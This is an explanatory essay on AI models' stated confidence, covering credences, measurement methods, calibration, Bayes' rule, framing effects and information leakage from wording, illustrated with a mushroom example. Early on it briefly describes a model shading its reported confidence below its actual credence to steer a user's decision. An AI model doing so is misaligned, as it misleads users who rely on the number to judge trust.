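# When Should Context Change an AI Model's Stated Confidence?

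## What is a model's stated confidence, and what can change around it?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). When someone asks it how likely a claim is, it can reply with a number, such as 80%, or a phrase, such as "fairly sure". That reply is its stated confidence. People use it to judge how far to trust an answer, and software can use it to decide when to withhold an answer or pass a question to a stronger model. Stated confidence is less useful for both purposes if it changes for no good reason. A model can give different figures for the same claim when the surrounding conversation changes, and only some of these shifts are warranted, meaning that the change in context rationally supports them.

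Suppose a walker photographs a mushroom and asks a model whether it is edible, and the model replies that it is 80% confident that it is. Considering only one change after this reply helps to keep the possibilities apart.

| What changes | The new situation |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The walker adds a second photograph of the same mushroom |
| Wording | The talk is of a "20% chance it is not edible" |
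| Stakes | A child is about to eat the mushroom |
| Audience | A botanist is asking |
| User's opinion | The walker adds, "I think it's poisonous" |
| Elicitation format | The walker asks for a rating from 1 to 5 instead of a percentage |

Few people would object if the second photograph changed the number, or if the 1–5 scale only rounded it. The other rows are harder to judge, partly because "confidence" can mean several things.

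### Credence, report and decision

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability between 0 and 1. The report is the confidence that appears on the screen. The decision is what the model or the user then does, such as advising against a meal. With a credence of 0.8 that a mushroom is edible, it makes sense to take it home and look it up in a guidebook, but not to eat it. The two actions have different decision thresholds. An action's threshold is the confidence above which it is worth the risk of being wrong. If eating a poisonous mushroom is 99 times as bad as eating an edible one is good, the threshold for eating is 99%.

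A model's stated confidence can also change while its credence stays the same. If a model says "40%" because a child is nearby, but its credence is still 0.8, it has shaded its report to influence a decision. The walker sees only the number and can't tell whether the model's credence changed too.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn the separation into a statistical model. They suppose that for each case a language model has one hidden number z between 0 and 1. If a prompt asks for a probability, the replies scatter around z. If it asks for a yes-or-no decision, the chance of a yes follows

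logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The chance of a yes rises with z and passes one half at the decision threshold. Each prompt can have its own threshold, while z stays the same across prompts about the same case.

Suppose a model gives an event a 60% probability but turns down a bet on it at 2:1. The bet wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't, so it gains points on average whenever the probability is above one third. The refusal looks incoherent, but the stated 60% may misreport the model's credence, the model may act as if averse to risk, or it may have no stable credence at all. A single refusal isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

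### Confidence in a claim and confidence in an answer

The question "How likely is it that this mushroom is edible?" is about a claim, while "How sure are you of your answer?" is about the model's own reply. The two are easy to confuse when the question is yes-or-no, because the answers can be the same number. A model with a credence of 0.8 that the mushroom is edible will answer "edible" and be 80% sure of that answer. But if its credence is 0.3, its best answer is "not edible", and its confidence in that answer is 70%.

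The gap widens with more options. Suppose the model gives 45% to species A, 35% to species B and 20% to species C, and only C is poisonous. Its credence that the mushroom is edible is 80%, but its confidence in its best identification is 45%. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) defines a model's confidence in its own answer as its highest credence in any possible answer.

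A model's stated confidence can also depend on whose answer it is rating. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026), five open models rated answers to questions they had got wrong. They gave their own wrong answers 4.4 percentage points more confidence than another model's wrong answers to the same questions, although the prompt did not identify who had written each answer.

### Three ways to measure it

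*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) sorts the usual measurements of confidence into three groups, each with its own weakness.

The simplest way to find out a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. As Matta and colleagues point out, this assumes that the model has accurate access to its own state and can express it as a number. Models also normally pick each token at random, weighted by probability, so a reply of 80% may be one of several the model could have given, and Keeling and Street conclude that a single report can't directly indicate a credence.

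Another method skips the reply and reads the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. These are probabilities of words, so something has to connect them to claims. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose putting the question "Is it the case that p?" and adding up the probability of every way of assenting, as(p), and every way of dissenting, ds(p). The credence is then

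cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If "yes" and its equivalents have a probability of 0.56, "no" and its equivalents have 0.14, and the rest goes to evasions, the credence is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.14) = 0.8. Keeling and Street reject this kind of formula because "probably" and "unsure" are also legitimate attitudes to a claim, and they see no obvious way to merge a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave out such hedges deliberately, so they can ask whether a model's hedges match its credence. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't address the other objection, that equivalent questions can yield different token probabilities and the formula provides no basis for preferring one phrasing. The text before the answer also matters a great deal. When Kim and Kang held each answer fixed, its average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732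 after the prompt that had produced it.

The remaining method is to ask the same question many times and count. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, the researcher infers a confidence of about 95%. If it names him 40 times, and two other directors 25 and 35 times, the inference is about 40%. The trouble is that the count depends on settings that the user controls. One of them, temperature, divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities:

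p(k) = e^(x(k)/T) / Σ e^(x(i)/T),

where x(k) is the raw score of token k and T is the temperature. Take a model that answers "edible" 80% of the time and "poisonous" 20% of the time at T = 1, which is odds of 4 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds are squared, to 16 to 1, and "edible" comes up 94% of the time. At T = 2 they fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. Nothing about the mushroom or the model's training has changed. Keeling and Street suggest fixing T = 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from the full range of tokens. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the spread of answers should mirror a credence. Matta and colleagues call the missing premise "sampling faithfulness". It is a strong premise: someone who is 80% sure and wants to be right as often as possible will answer "edible" every time, not eight times in ten.

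In practice, counting how often repeated answers agree can still work better than using token probabilities or stated confidence. On short factual questions, Matta and colleagues tested how often each measure ranked a right answer above a wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5. For their main model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen, agreement among repeated answers scored 0.825, token probabilities 0.596 and stated confidence 0.559.

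### Do models have credences at all?

All of these methods assume there is something to measure. Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute confidence to a model mean it literally, as a claim about internal states that help cause its behaviour. They find it plausible that such states exist but consider the evidence inconclusive. A model's reports about itself are weak evidence, because its training rewards imitating human text. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate network, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, and it does better than chance. This shows that the activity contains information about truth, but it doesn't establish that the model holds a degree of belief.

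Hofweber and colleagues argue that an internal state is a belief only if truth is the standard for judging it. Falsely believing that you are head chef at a French restaurant is a mistake, while imagining it is not. If a model is trained only to predict text, the only standard for its internal states is how well they predict text, including false text. On this view, the model has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. Further training that rewards truthful answers can supply the missing standard, but Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward answers they think are true, which may not be.

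Other accounts of belief have weaker requirements. According to dispositionalism, to believe something is to be disposed to act in suitable ways. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that almost all the theories it surveys, including dispositionalism, allow language agents (systems in which a language model directs actions) to have beliefs. Sceptics can still question whether those beliefs are stable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes model beliefs as far more dependent on context than those of humans or animals, partly because a description of a situation can easily prompt a model to play a role. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) goes further and argues that a language model's credences attach to phrasings, not to the claims they express. It adds that a pure language model would refute this view if its credences stayed coherent under paraphrase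 and translation, and across everything a claim entails.

Smolin and Wilder provide the best evidence on the other side. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts per case, three for a probability judgment in some form and 13 for a decision. They then inferred z from one kind of response and used it to predict the other kind. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the best models, one plain request for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Weaker models did much worse, and their decision thresholds moved when the same payoffs were worded differently.

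Matta and colleagues found a conflicting result with two-step questions, such as who governs the city where a certain person was born. Anyone who can answer the whole question can answer its second step once told the city, so confidence in the whole question should never be higher than confidence in the second step. It was higher in 31% of cases. They measured confidence by counting answers, so the inconsistency may come from the credences or from the counting.

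The two findings are compatible. Smolin and Wilder tested whether one number explains what a model does about a single claim, while the two-step questions test whether a model's numbers for different claims fit together. The two sets of tests also used different models. It seems reasonable to say that capable models have credences in a working sense, where a credence is the number that best predicts a model's reports and choices about a claim. A sceptic can accept that and still deny that the model believes anything, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge.

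In one experiment, a model reasoned about the same case several times and gave a probability after each run. About half of the variation in its answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning that preceded the question. A model's credence therefore depends partly on the particular conversation. This complicates every row of the mushroom table, because two copies of one model can differ about the same photograph even when they are given the same input.

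### Calibration and the Brier score

Whatever a model's stated confidence represents, we can check it against outcomes. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence are true. Calibration is a property of many judgments together, and a single judgment can't confirm or refute it.

A model can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. Suppose that 80 of 100 photographed mushrooms are edible. A model that gives 80% for every photograph is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone distinguish the edible mushrooms from the rest. A second model gives 100% to 60 mushrooms, all edible, and 50% to the other 40, of which 20 are edible. It is also calibrated, and far more helpful. The first model lacks what Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call sharpness, the concentration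 of the forecasts.

The Brier score rewards both. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced it for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In its common modern form, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. On the hundred mushrooms, the model that always gives 80% scores 0.16 and the sharper one scores 0.10. Brier's original version adds the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. On that scale, ten real forecasts, with rain on three of the occasions, scored 0.19, whereas forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

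The score also makes it pay to report one's true credence. Let a model's credence be 0.8 and its report q. By its own lights the penalty will be (1 − q)² with probability 0.8 and q² with probability 0.2, so it should expect

0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q² = 0.16 + (q − 0.8)².

The last term is zero only at q = 0.8. Reporting either 100% or 60% raises the expected penalty from 0.16 to 0.20. Brier warned that a forecaster who tries to beat this score with unjustified certainties is "fooling nobody but himself". Gneiting and Raftery call a rule strictly proper if reporting your true probability is the only way to get the best expected score. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square, the expected penalty would be 0.8 − 0.6q, and the best report would be 100% rather than 80%.

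### Bayes' rule in odds form

The Brier score gives a reason to report a credence honestly and is silent on how the credence should move when evidence arrives. That is the job of Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds, as Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, presents it:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A credence of 80% that the mushroom is edible means prior odds of 4 to 1. Suppose the second photograph shows a cup-like sac at the base of the stem. Suppose also that, among mushrooms resembling the one in the first photograph, 5% of the edible ones and 40% of the inedible ones have such a sac. The likelihood ratio is then 5 to 40, or 1 to 8. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 4 to 8, so the credence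 falls from 80% to 33%.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 does not change the odds. A hungry child is about as likely to be beside an edible mushroom as a poisonous one, so the child's arrival gives the model almost no reason to change its confidence from 80%, even though it may be a strong reason to keep the mushroom away from the child.

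## What does the invariance principle demand of confidence?

Rewording a claim usually adds no evidence about it. "The mushroom is edible" and "the mushroom is not inedible" are true in the same circumstances, so a model that is 80% confident of one should be 80% confident of the other. This reasoning applies description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should get the same judgment. The principle comes from the theory of choice, and choices depend on values as well as beliefs, so extending it to confidence takes a separate argument.

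### The principle and the disease problem

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman define invariance as the requirement that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". They count it among the principles behind expected utility theory, which tells a rational agent to pick the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Several theorists have given up another of these principles, transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. But according to Tversky and Kahneman, everyone accepts invariance, and most theories don't list it as an axiom because they already assume it when they describe the options. They also call it extensionality, a term they credit to the economist Kenneth Arrow, author of *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*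 (1981). In logic, the extension of an expression is what it refers to, and a judgment is extensional if it depends on that alone.

People break the principle easily. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, then chose between two programmes. One group read descriptions of the programmes in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of deaths.

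| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so each column describes a single programme in two ways. Most people still chose the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the same people both versions and discussed the difference with them, many wanted to keep their conflicting choices but also to be consistent. Experienced physicians were as sensitive to the wording as patients were in a similar problem about lung cancer treatments.

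Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Suppose that saving n lives has a value of √n and losing n lives has a value of −√n. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but this example leaves that out. Saving 200 people for certain is worth 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so people prefer the certain option. Losing 400 for certain is worth −20, while a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth −16.3, so people prefer the gamble.

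The probabilities are the same in both calculations, so someone can reverse their choice in the disease problem without changing any belief about what will happen. The same may be true of Smolin and Wilder's weaker models, whose decision thresholds moved with the wording of the payoffs. A framing effect on choices is therefore poor evidence that framing also changes confidence.

### From choices to credences

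Probability theory has its own version of invariance. It assigns numbers to propositions, which are the claims that sentences express. For this purpose, two sentences that are true in all the same circumstances express the same proposition, so they must have the same probability. An agent that gives the proposition 0.80 under one wording and 0.60 under another breaks the rules of probability and, as the betting argument shows, can lose money as a result.

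Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the mushroom is edible and nothing if it isn't. A model with a credence of 0.80 that the mushroom is edible should regard 0.80 as a fair price, whether buying or selling. If its credence is 0.80 that the mushroom is "edible" but only 0.60 that it is "not inedible", a trader can sell it a ticket on "edible" for 0.80, then buy the same ticket back for 0.60 by calling it a ticket on "not inedible". The model no longer holds a ticket, so it has lost 0.20 whether or not the mushroom is edible.

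The trick also works with opposites. If the model gives 0.80 to "edible" and 0.40 to "inedible", it will pay 1.20 in total for a ticket on each. Exactly one ticket will pay 1, so the model again loses 0.20 for certain.

People accept similar losses when they consider two decisions separately. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people a pair of choices to make together. In one, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000. In the other, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, the popular choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The other two options give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. Only 3% chose that pair, but everyone chose it when Tversky and Kahneman presented the options already combined.

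One objection is that a model giving advice about mushrooms never has to bet and could turn the trader away. The usual reply is that the model's mistake is valuing the same ticket at two prices, and the lost money is only a symptom. We can also make the point without bets by using the Brier score.

If the mushroom is edible, reports of 0.80 and 0.60 receive penalties of 0.04 and 0.16, an average of 0.10. If it is inedible, the penalties are 0.64 and 0.36, an average of 0.50. A model that reported 0.70 under both wordings would receive a penalty of 0.09 or 0.49, which is 0.01 lower than the average in either case. In general, replacing two reports with their average lowers the average penalty by the square of half the gap between them. A gap of 40 points therefore adds 0.04 to the average penalty, while a gap of two points adds only 0.0001, so small inconsistencies hardly matter.

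Neither argument shows which number is right. If the evidence supports 95%, a model that says 70% in every context is still wrong. A model that gives 50% to every claim satisfies invariance but is useless. The principle also applies only when the evidence stays the same, so a model can go from 80% to 33% after seeing a second photograph without violating it.

### How people break the principle in judging probabilities

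The disease problem concerns preferences, but people's probability judgments depend on wording too. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. On their account, each description has a certain amount of support, roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is A's share of the total support:

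P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The theory's main prediction is that "unpacking" a general description, which means replacing it with a list of the cases it covers, tends to raise its support and so its judged probability. In the standard example, people tend to give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" than to death from "a natural cause", although both descriptions cover the same deaths.

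The mushroom case could go the same way. Suppose "edible" has a support of 8 and "inedible" has a support of 2, so the judged probability that the mushroom is edible is 80%. The walker then asks, about the same photograph, whether the mushroom is edible or "a death cap, a webcap or some other inedible mushroom". If the list raises the support for "inedible" from 2 to 4, the probability of "edible" falls to 8/12, or 67%. If the walker had instead listed edible species and raised the support for "edible" from 8 to 12, the probability would have risen to 12/14, or 86%.

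The formula also implies that P(A, B) and P(B, A) add up to 1, so someone who gives "edible" 80% will give "inedible" 20%. Tversky and Koehler's experiments agreed with this. But with three or more possibilities, people's judgments were subadditive, meaning that they gave the parts more probability in total than the whole. For example, someone might give 10% to a death cap, 10% to a webcap and 15% to any other inedible species, but only 20% to "inedible". Checking that a model's figures for "edible" and "inedible" add up to 100% would therefore miss this error. Judgments were also more subadditive when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies.

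Unpacking doesn't always raise the judged probability. In later experiments, students gave a lower probability to death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" than to death from "a natural cause". Weak examples seem to make the whole category look less likely. This counts against the general form of the unpacking prediction, but it still violates invariance, because both descriptions cover the same deaths.

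A longer description can sometimes lead to a better judgment. If listing webcaps leads a model to account for them when it otherwise wouldn't, its lower figure for "edible" may be better informed. But the model already had that information, so its figure should have reflected it under the short description too. Support theory describes how people judge, not how they should.

### Can conflicting values justify two credences?

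The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez (2022) argues in *Against extensionality* that rational judgments don't have to be invariant, because some framing effects are rational. In the classic experiments, he says, people usually fail to notice that two descriptions are equivalent, and they revise their judgments when someone points it out. He focuses on people who know that the descriptions are equivalent and still evaluate them differently.

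His main example is Agamemnon, who is leading the Greek fleet to Troy in Aeschylus's play. The goddess Artemis has stopped the wind, and the fleet can sail only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Bermúdez attributes two preferences to him:

- He prefers Following Artemis's Will to Failing his Ships and People.
- He prefers Failing his Ships and People to Murdering his Daughter.

Agamemnon knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls Agamemnon's preferences "quasi-cyclical". He agrees that a true cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, is irrational, because every option is worse than some other. But he denies that Agamemnon's preferences form a true cycle, because he holds that people only have preferences between outcomes described in a particular way.

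Bermúdez's case for calling these preferences rational starts from the idea that we prefer things for reasons. Some reasons are visible only under a particular frame, so someone facing a complicated decision ought to consider it under several. If the frames bring out conflicting values, the resulting preferences may conflict too. He considers these preferences rational because the process that produced them was rational.

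The article drew 27 commentaries. Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, replies that Agamemnon's preferences hold only when all else is equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea can consistently choose tea over an overpriced, watery coffee. Agamemnon would normally rather fail his fleet than kill his daughter, but he may decide that this occasion is an exception. He can then hold both preferences, and his final judgment about the sacrifice needn't depend on how anyone describes it. Sarah Fisher, in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (2022), objects that because Agamemnon knows both frames describe one outcome, there is no good reason to restrict his preferences to framed versions of it.

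Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, questions whether such preferences exist. He argues that preferences guide action, so a person who deliberately does one thing instead of another can't prefer the other. Macbeth, another of Bermúdez's examples, kills King Duncan and may also wish to spare him, but Dohrn sees no need to call that wish a preference. In a reply that Dohrn quotes, Bermúdez says that we can't always merge our reasons into one overall preference, because some lose their force once we step back from the frame. Dohrn answers that this shows only that an overall preference would leave those reasons out.

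Lau's reading of Agamemnon seems the simplest, although a defender of Bermúdez could say it assumes that Agamemnon can reach a final judgment. His difficulty is that loyalty to his fleet and love for his daughter may have no common scale. Credence doesn't depend on who is right about this, because its only standard is whether the claim is true. Agamemnon can be torn over whether to make the sacrifice, but calling it "murder" shouldn't change how likely he thinks it is to bring back the wind.

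Even Bermúdez's own conditions support this conclusion. In a passage that Dohrn quotes, Bermúdez allows us to view a situation under several frames only if they don't contradict each other and none of them rests on false beliefs. A frame on which the mushroom is 80% likely to be edible contradicts one on which it is 60% likely. Dohrn compares framed preferences to beliefs about Hesperus and Phosphorus, the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. Someone can rationally believe that they are different bodies only if they don't know that they are the same. Agamemnon can't claim such ignorance, and neither could someone who gave two sentences different credences while knowing that they made the same claim.

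Frames could still affect credence by drawing attention to different evidence. Talk of "wild food" might bring edible species to mind, and talk of "poisoning" their toxic lookalikes. Evidence differs from values here because Bayes' rule puts conflicting evidence on a single scale. If one observation has a likelihood ratio of 4 and an independent one has a ratio of 1/8, together they multiply the odds by 1/2, whichever comes to mind first. It makes sense to consider a claim under several frames to collect the evidence, but the credence should then be the same under all of them.

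### What does ignorance excuse?

Both the betting argument and Agamemnon's case involve equivalent descriptions, but an agent may not know that they are equivalent. In *Description invariance*, Fisher (2023) asks what the principle requires of such agents. She imagines a history student who admires Cicero's speeches and thinks less of Tully's, not knowing that Cicero and Tully are the same man. The student is missing a fact but isn't incoherent.

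Ignorance doesn't always excuse a difference in judgment. In Fisher's other example, a customer tries on a yellow dress without knowing that it is by Givenchy. If she would rate its fit higher on hearing it called "the Givenchy one" than on hearing it called "the yellow one", her ignorance doesn't justify the difference, because the brand doesn't affect how the dress fits her. Fisher therefore allows the exception only when the agent doesn't know that the descriptions refer to the same object, thinks they may refer to objects with different properties, and would be right to judge those objects differently.

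Fisher writes about evaluations, but the same conditions make sense for credences. "Porcini" and "penny bun" are names for the same edible mushroom. A model that lacks this information could reasonably be 99% confident that porcini are edible and 70% confident that penny buns are. It is harder to judge a model that gives those two figures and then, when asked, correctly answers that the names refer to the same species.

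Under Tversky and Kahneman's version of the invariance principle, two descriptions should lead to the same choice if the agent would see on reflection that they are equivalent, "even without the benefit of such reflection". Fisher rejects this test because comparing two descriptions side by side is a different task from judging one of them, and people may interpret the words differently in each task. Someone who hears only that a basketball player "made 40% of his shots" may take it to mean at least 40%, and someone who hears only that a player "missed 60%" may take it to mean at least 60%. On these readings, the first player could be better than the second. Fisher cites evidence that some framing effects depend on such readings, and other studies in which the readings couldn't explain the whole effect.

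This defence hardly applies to a model that states its own confidence. The questions "How likely is it that the mushroom is edible?" and "How likely is it that the mushroom is inedible?" contain no percentage to misread, because the model supplies the percentage in its answer. Other words can be ambiguous. "Edible" might mean safe when raw in one conversation and safe when cooked in another, but those are different claims, and invariance doesn't require the same number for both.

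A better defence is that a model may have knowledge without using it. When it says that porcini and penny buns are the same, it shows that it can retrieve the fact when asked directly, but not that it used the fact in its earlier answer. Fisher raises a related worry, that agents may break the principle without making a rational error because they haven't worked out everything their beliefs imply. This seems a fair excuse when it takes a page of algebra to show that two claims are equivalent, but it is a weak one for "edible" and "not inedible", whose equivalence is easy to see.

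We can remove the excuse by telling the model that the names refer to the same species before asking about either. If it still gives 99% for one and 70% for the other, ignorance of the equivalence can't explain the gap. Even if a model has a good excuse, a walker who asks about penny buns gets a less confident answer than the model's knowledge supports, and has no way of knowing it.

Fisher's final version of the principle adds an exception for agents who know that two descriptions fit the same object but don't know that the surrounding context is the same. People are more likely to say that a player "made 40%" when that is a good record by the standards of the game, so the wording is evidence that the record is good. Similarly, a walker who asks "Is this mushroom poisonous?" instead of "Is this mushroom edible?" may have noticed something worrying about it. A model can justifiably become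 less confident that the mushroom is safe, because the wording has given it new evidence.

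## When is a change of wording itself evidence?

People often have reasons for choosing one wording over another, and the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie base a theory of framing on this fact. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), they argue that two wordings can be logically equivalent, so that each is true whenever the other is, and still differ in what a listener can learn from them, because the speaker's choice reveals something that neither wording states. They call this information leakage.

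### Why logical equivalence is not enough

Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing effects and rationality* that a change of wording can be evidence in conversation, even when the two wordings, A and B, are logically equivalent. A listener learns that a speaker said "A", and believes A because of that. "The speaker said 'A'" and "the speaker said 'B'" are different facts, and different conclusions can follow from them. Sher and McKenzie accept that whatever follows from A also follows from B, so someone who learned only the bare fact A should end up with the same beliefs as someone who learned only B. They deny that this applies to conversation, because a listener there also learns which wording the speaker used.

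The proof takes one line of probability theory. Let C be some background condition, and suppose that speakers choose "A" over "B" more often when C holds than when it doesn't:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C).

By Bayes' rule, P(C | "A") > P(C | "B"), so hearing "A" rather than "B" is evidence for C, even though A and B make the same claim.

Two wordings are information equivalent if the choice between them tells the listener nothing relevant to the judgment at hand. Sher and McKenzie replace logical equivalence with this condition, so their revised principle requires the same response only to information-equivalent descriptions. When two wordings are not information equivalent, a listener who responds differently to them may be using evidence that an identical response would ignore. A framing effect therefore proves irrationality only if the wordings are information equivalent.

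Whether a change of wording is relevant depends on what the model is deciding. A walker who asks "Could this kill me?" about a mushroom may be afraid, which matters to how the model should phrase its reply. That fear should affect the model's confidence about the mushroom only if frightened walkers tend to hold more dangerous mushrooms than other walkers do.

### How far may a wording move confidence?

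Suppose the photograph alone supports 80% confidence that the mushroom is edible, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that walkers ask "How likely is it that this is not edible?" about 20% of poisonous mushrooms and 10% of edible ones, and otherwise ask how likely the mushroom is to be edible. The "not edible" wording is twice as common with poisonous mushrooms, so it halves the odds that the mushroom is edible to 2 to 1, which lowers confidence to 67%.

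The ordinary wording is also evidence, though weaker. Walkers use it for 90% of edible mushrooms and 80% of poisonous ones, so it raises the odds that a mushroom is edible to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. Walkers choose the ordinary wording 88% of the time, and the average of the probabilities for the two wordings, weighted by how often each comes up, is exactly 80%. A model that lowered its confidence for the alarming wording but never raised it for the ordinary one would be too pessimistic overall.

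If a coin flip determined the wording, each version would be equally likely whether the mushroom was poisonous or edible, so confidence should stay at 80%. In all three cases, Bayes' rule applies to the wording as it does to any other evidence.

Information leakage therefore justifies only as large a shift in confidence as the wording's likelihood ratio implies. If the "not edible" wording lowered a model's confidence that a mushroom was edible from 80% to 50%, the shift would be warranted only if walkers used that wording four times as often for poisonous mushrooms as for edible ones.

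The model has to estimate both probabilities given what it already knows. If the walker is worried about a white cap visible in the photograph, and the model has already considered the cap, lowering its confidence again because of the worry would count the cap twice. The wording adds evidence only if the walker has noticed something the photograph doesn't show, such as an odd smell.

### What speakers give away

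Sher and McKenzie point out in their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* that we can usually see at a glance whether two wordings are logically equivalent, but we have to study how people choose their words to find out whether they are information equivalent. McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson did this in 2003 with a 4-ounce cup filled to the 2-ounce line. According to Joyful Public Speaking's *Is the glass half full or half empty?* (2018), 88% of participants described the cup as half full if it had started empty. Only 31% did so if it had started full, and the other 69% called it half empty.

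These percentages give a likelihood ratio of 88 to 31, or about 2.8 to 1, for an empty start after "half full", and 69 to 12, or about 5.8 to 1, for a full start after "half empty". A listener who began with even odds should be 74% confident of an empty start after hearing "half full", and 85% confident of a full start after hearing "half empty". "Half empty" is the stronger evidence because it is the less usual wording. Listeners seem to respond to this difference. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reports that people inferred a full start from "half empty" more often than they inferred an empty start from "half full".

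Sher and McKenzie also tested speakers with dice. Each participant rolled a die six times and described the result. Some dice had five black sides and one white, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of participants described the result in terms of black if the die had one black side, compared with 36% if it had five. People tend to mention whatever is more abundant than they expected. To test listeners, Sher and McKenzie gave people a full cup and an empty cup. They asked them to pour water from one into the other, then set out either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full, and follow-up questionnaires suggested that participants had no idea what the experiment was about.

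Factors other than expectations also influence wording. Pander Maat, Staal and Holleman (2021), in *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components*, describe a tendency to mention the larger part and a tendency to mention the part that has grown. A teacher whose class has a 90% pass rate may talk about passes even if the rate has dropped, so the wording is weaker evidence about how the rate changed.

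None of this yet shows that inferences cause framing effects. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues tested this in 2017 by telling people that a basketball player either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. People who read "made" rated him as more valuable than people who read "missed" did. In another group, those who read "made" guessed that typical players make a smaller share of their shots. A third group read both percentages, along with one of the second group's guesses. As McKenzie and colleagues recount, this group also rated the player higher when the guess came from someone who had read "made", so the inference was enough to produce the effect without the difference in wording. In a second experiment, people who knew basketball well showed the usual effect for a medical treatment but a much smaller one for the player, presumably because they had less need to guess what was typical in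 basketball.

Information leakage doesn't yet explain why people reversed their choices in the disease problem. Each version of the problem uses the same frame for both options, so a defender of this explanation would have to show why describing outcomes as lives saved is evidence for the certain option in particular. In a preliminary study by Sher and McKenzie, 81% of people who preferred the certain option described it in terms of lives saved, while 48% of those who preferred the gamble described the certain option that way. But participants tended to describe the gamble in terms of both lives and deaths, unlike the original problem.

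### Wording and rarity

A 2000 experiment by McKenzie and Laurie Mikkelsen is closer to a model's confidence in a claim than the cups and basketball players are, because it asked people to judge how strongly evidence supported a hypothesis. Participants imagined a world where everyone has genotype A or B and personality type X or Y. Some tested the hypothesis "if a person has personality type Y, then he/she has genotype B", and others tested "if a person has genotype A, then he/she has personality type X". Each hypothesis is true exactly when the other is. Everyone then considered two people, one with A and X and one with B and Y. Both people fit both hypotheses, but most participants said that the person with the characteristics named in the hypothesis they were testing gave stronger support.

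Sher and McKenzie defend this apparent violation of invariance by arguing that people usually phrase such hypotheses in terms of rare events, and that a coincidence of rare events is stronger evidence than a coincidence of common ones. Suppose that 10% of the mushrooms in a wood have a sac at the base and 10% are poisonous. If sacs and poison always go together, 10% of the mushrooms will have both, but if they are unrelated, only 1% will. Finding a poisonous mushroom with a sac therefore favours a connection by 10 to 1. An edible mushroom without a sac turns up 90% of the time if there is a connection and 81% of the time if there isn't, a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Someone who hears "if it has a sac, it's poisonous" and infers from this phrasing that both features are rare should give more weight to a poisonous mushroom with a sac than to an edible one without.

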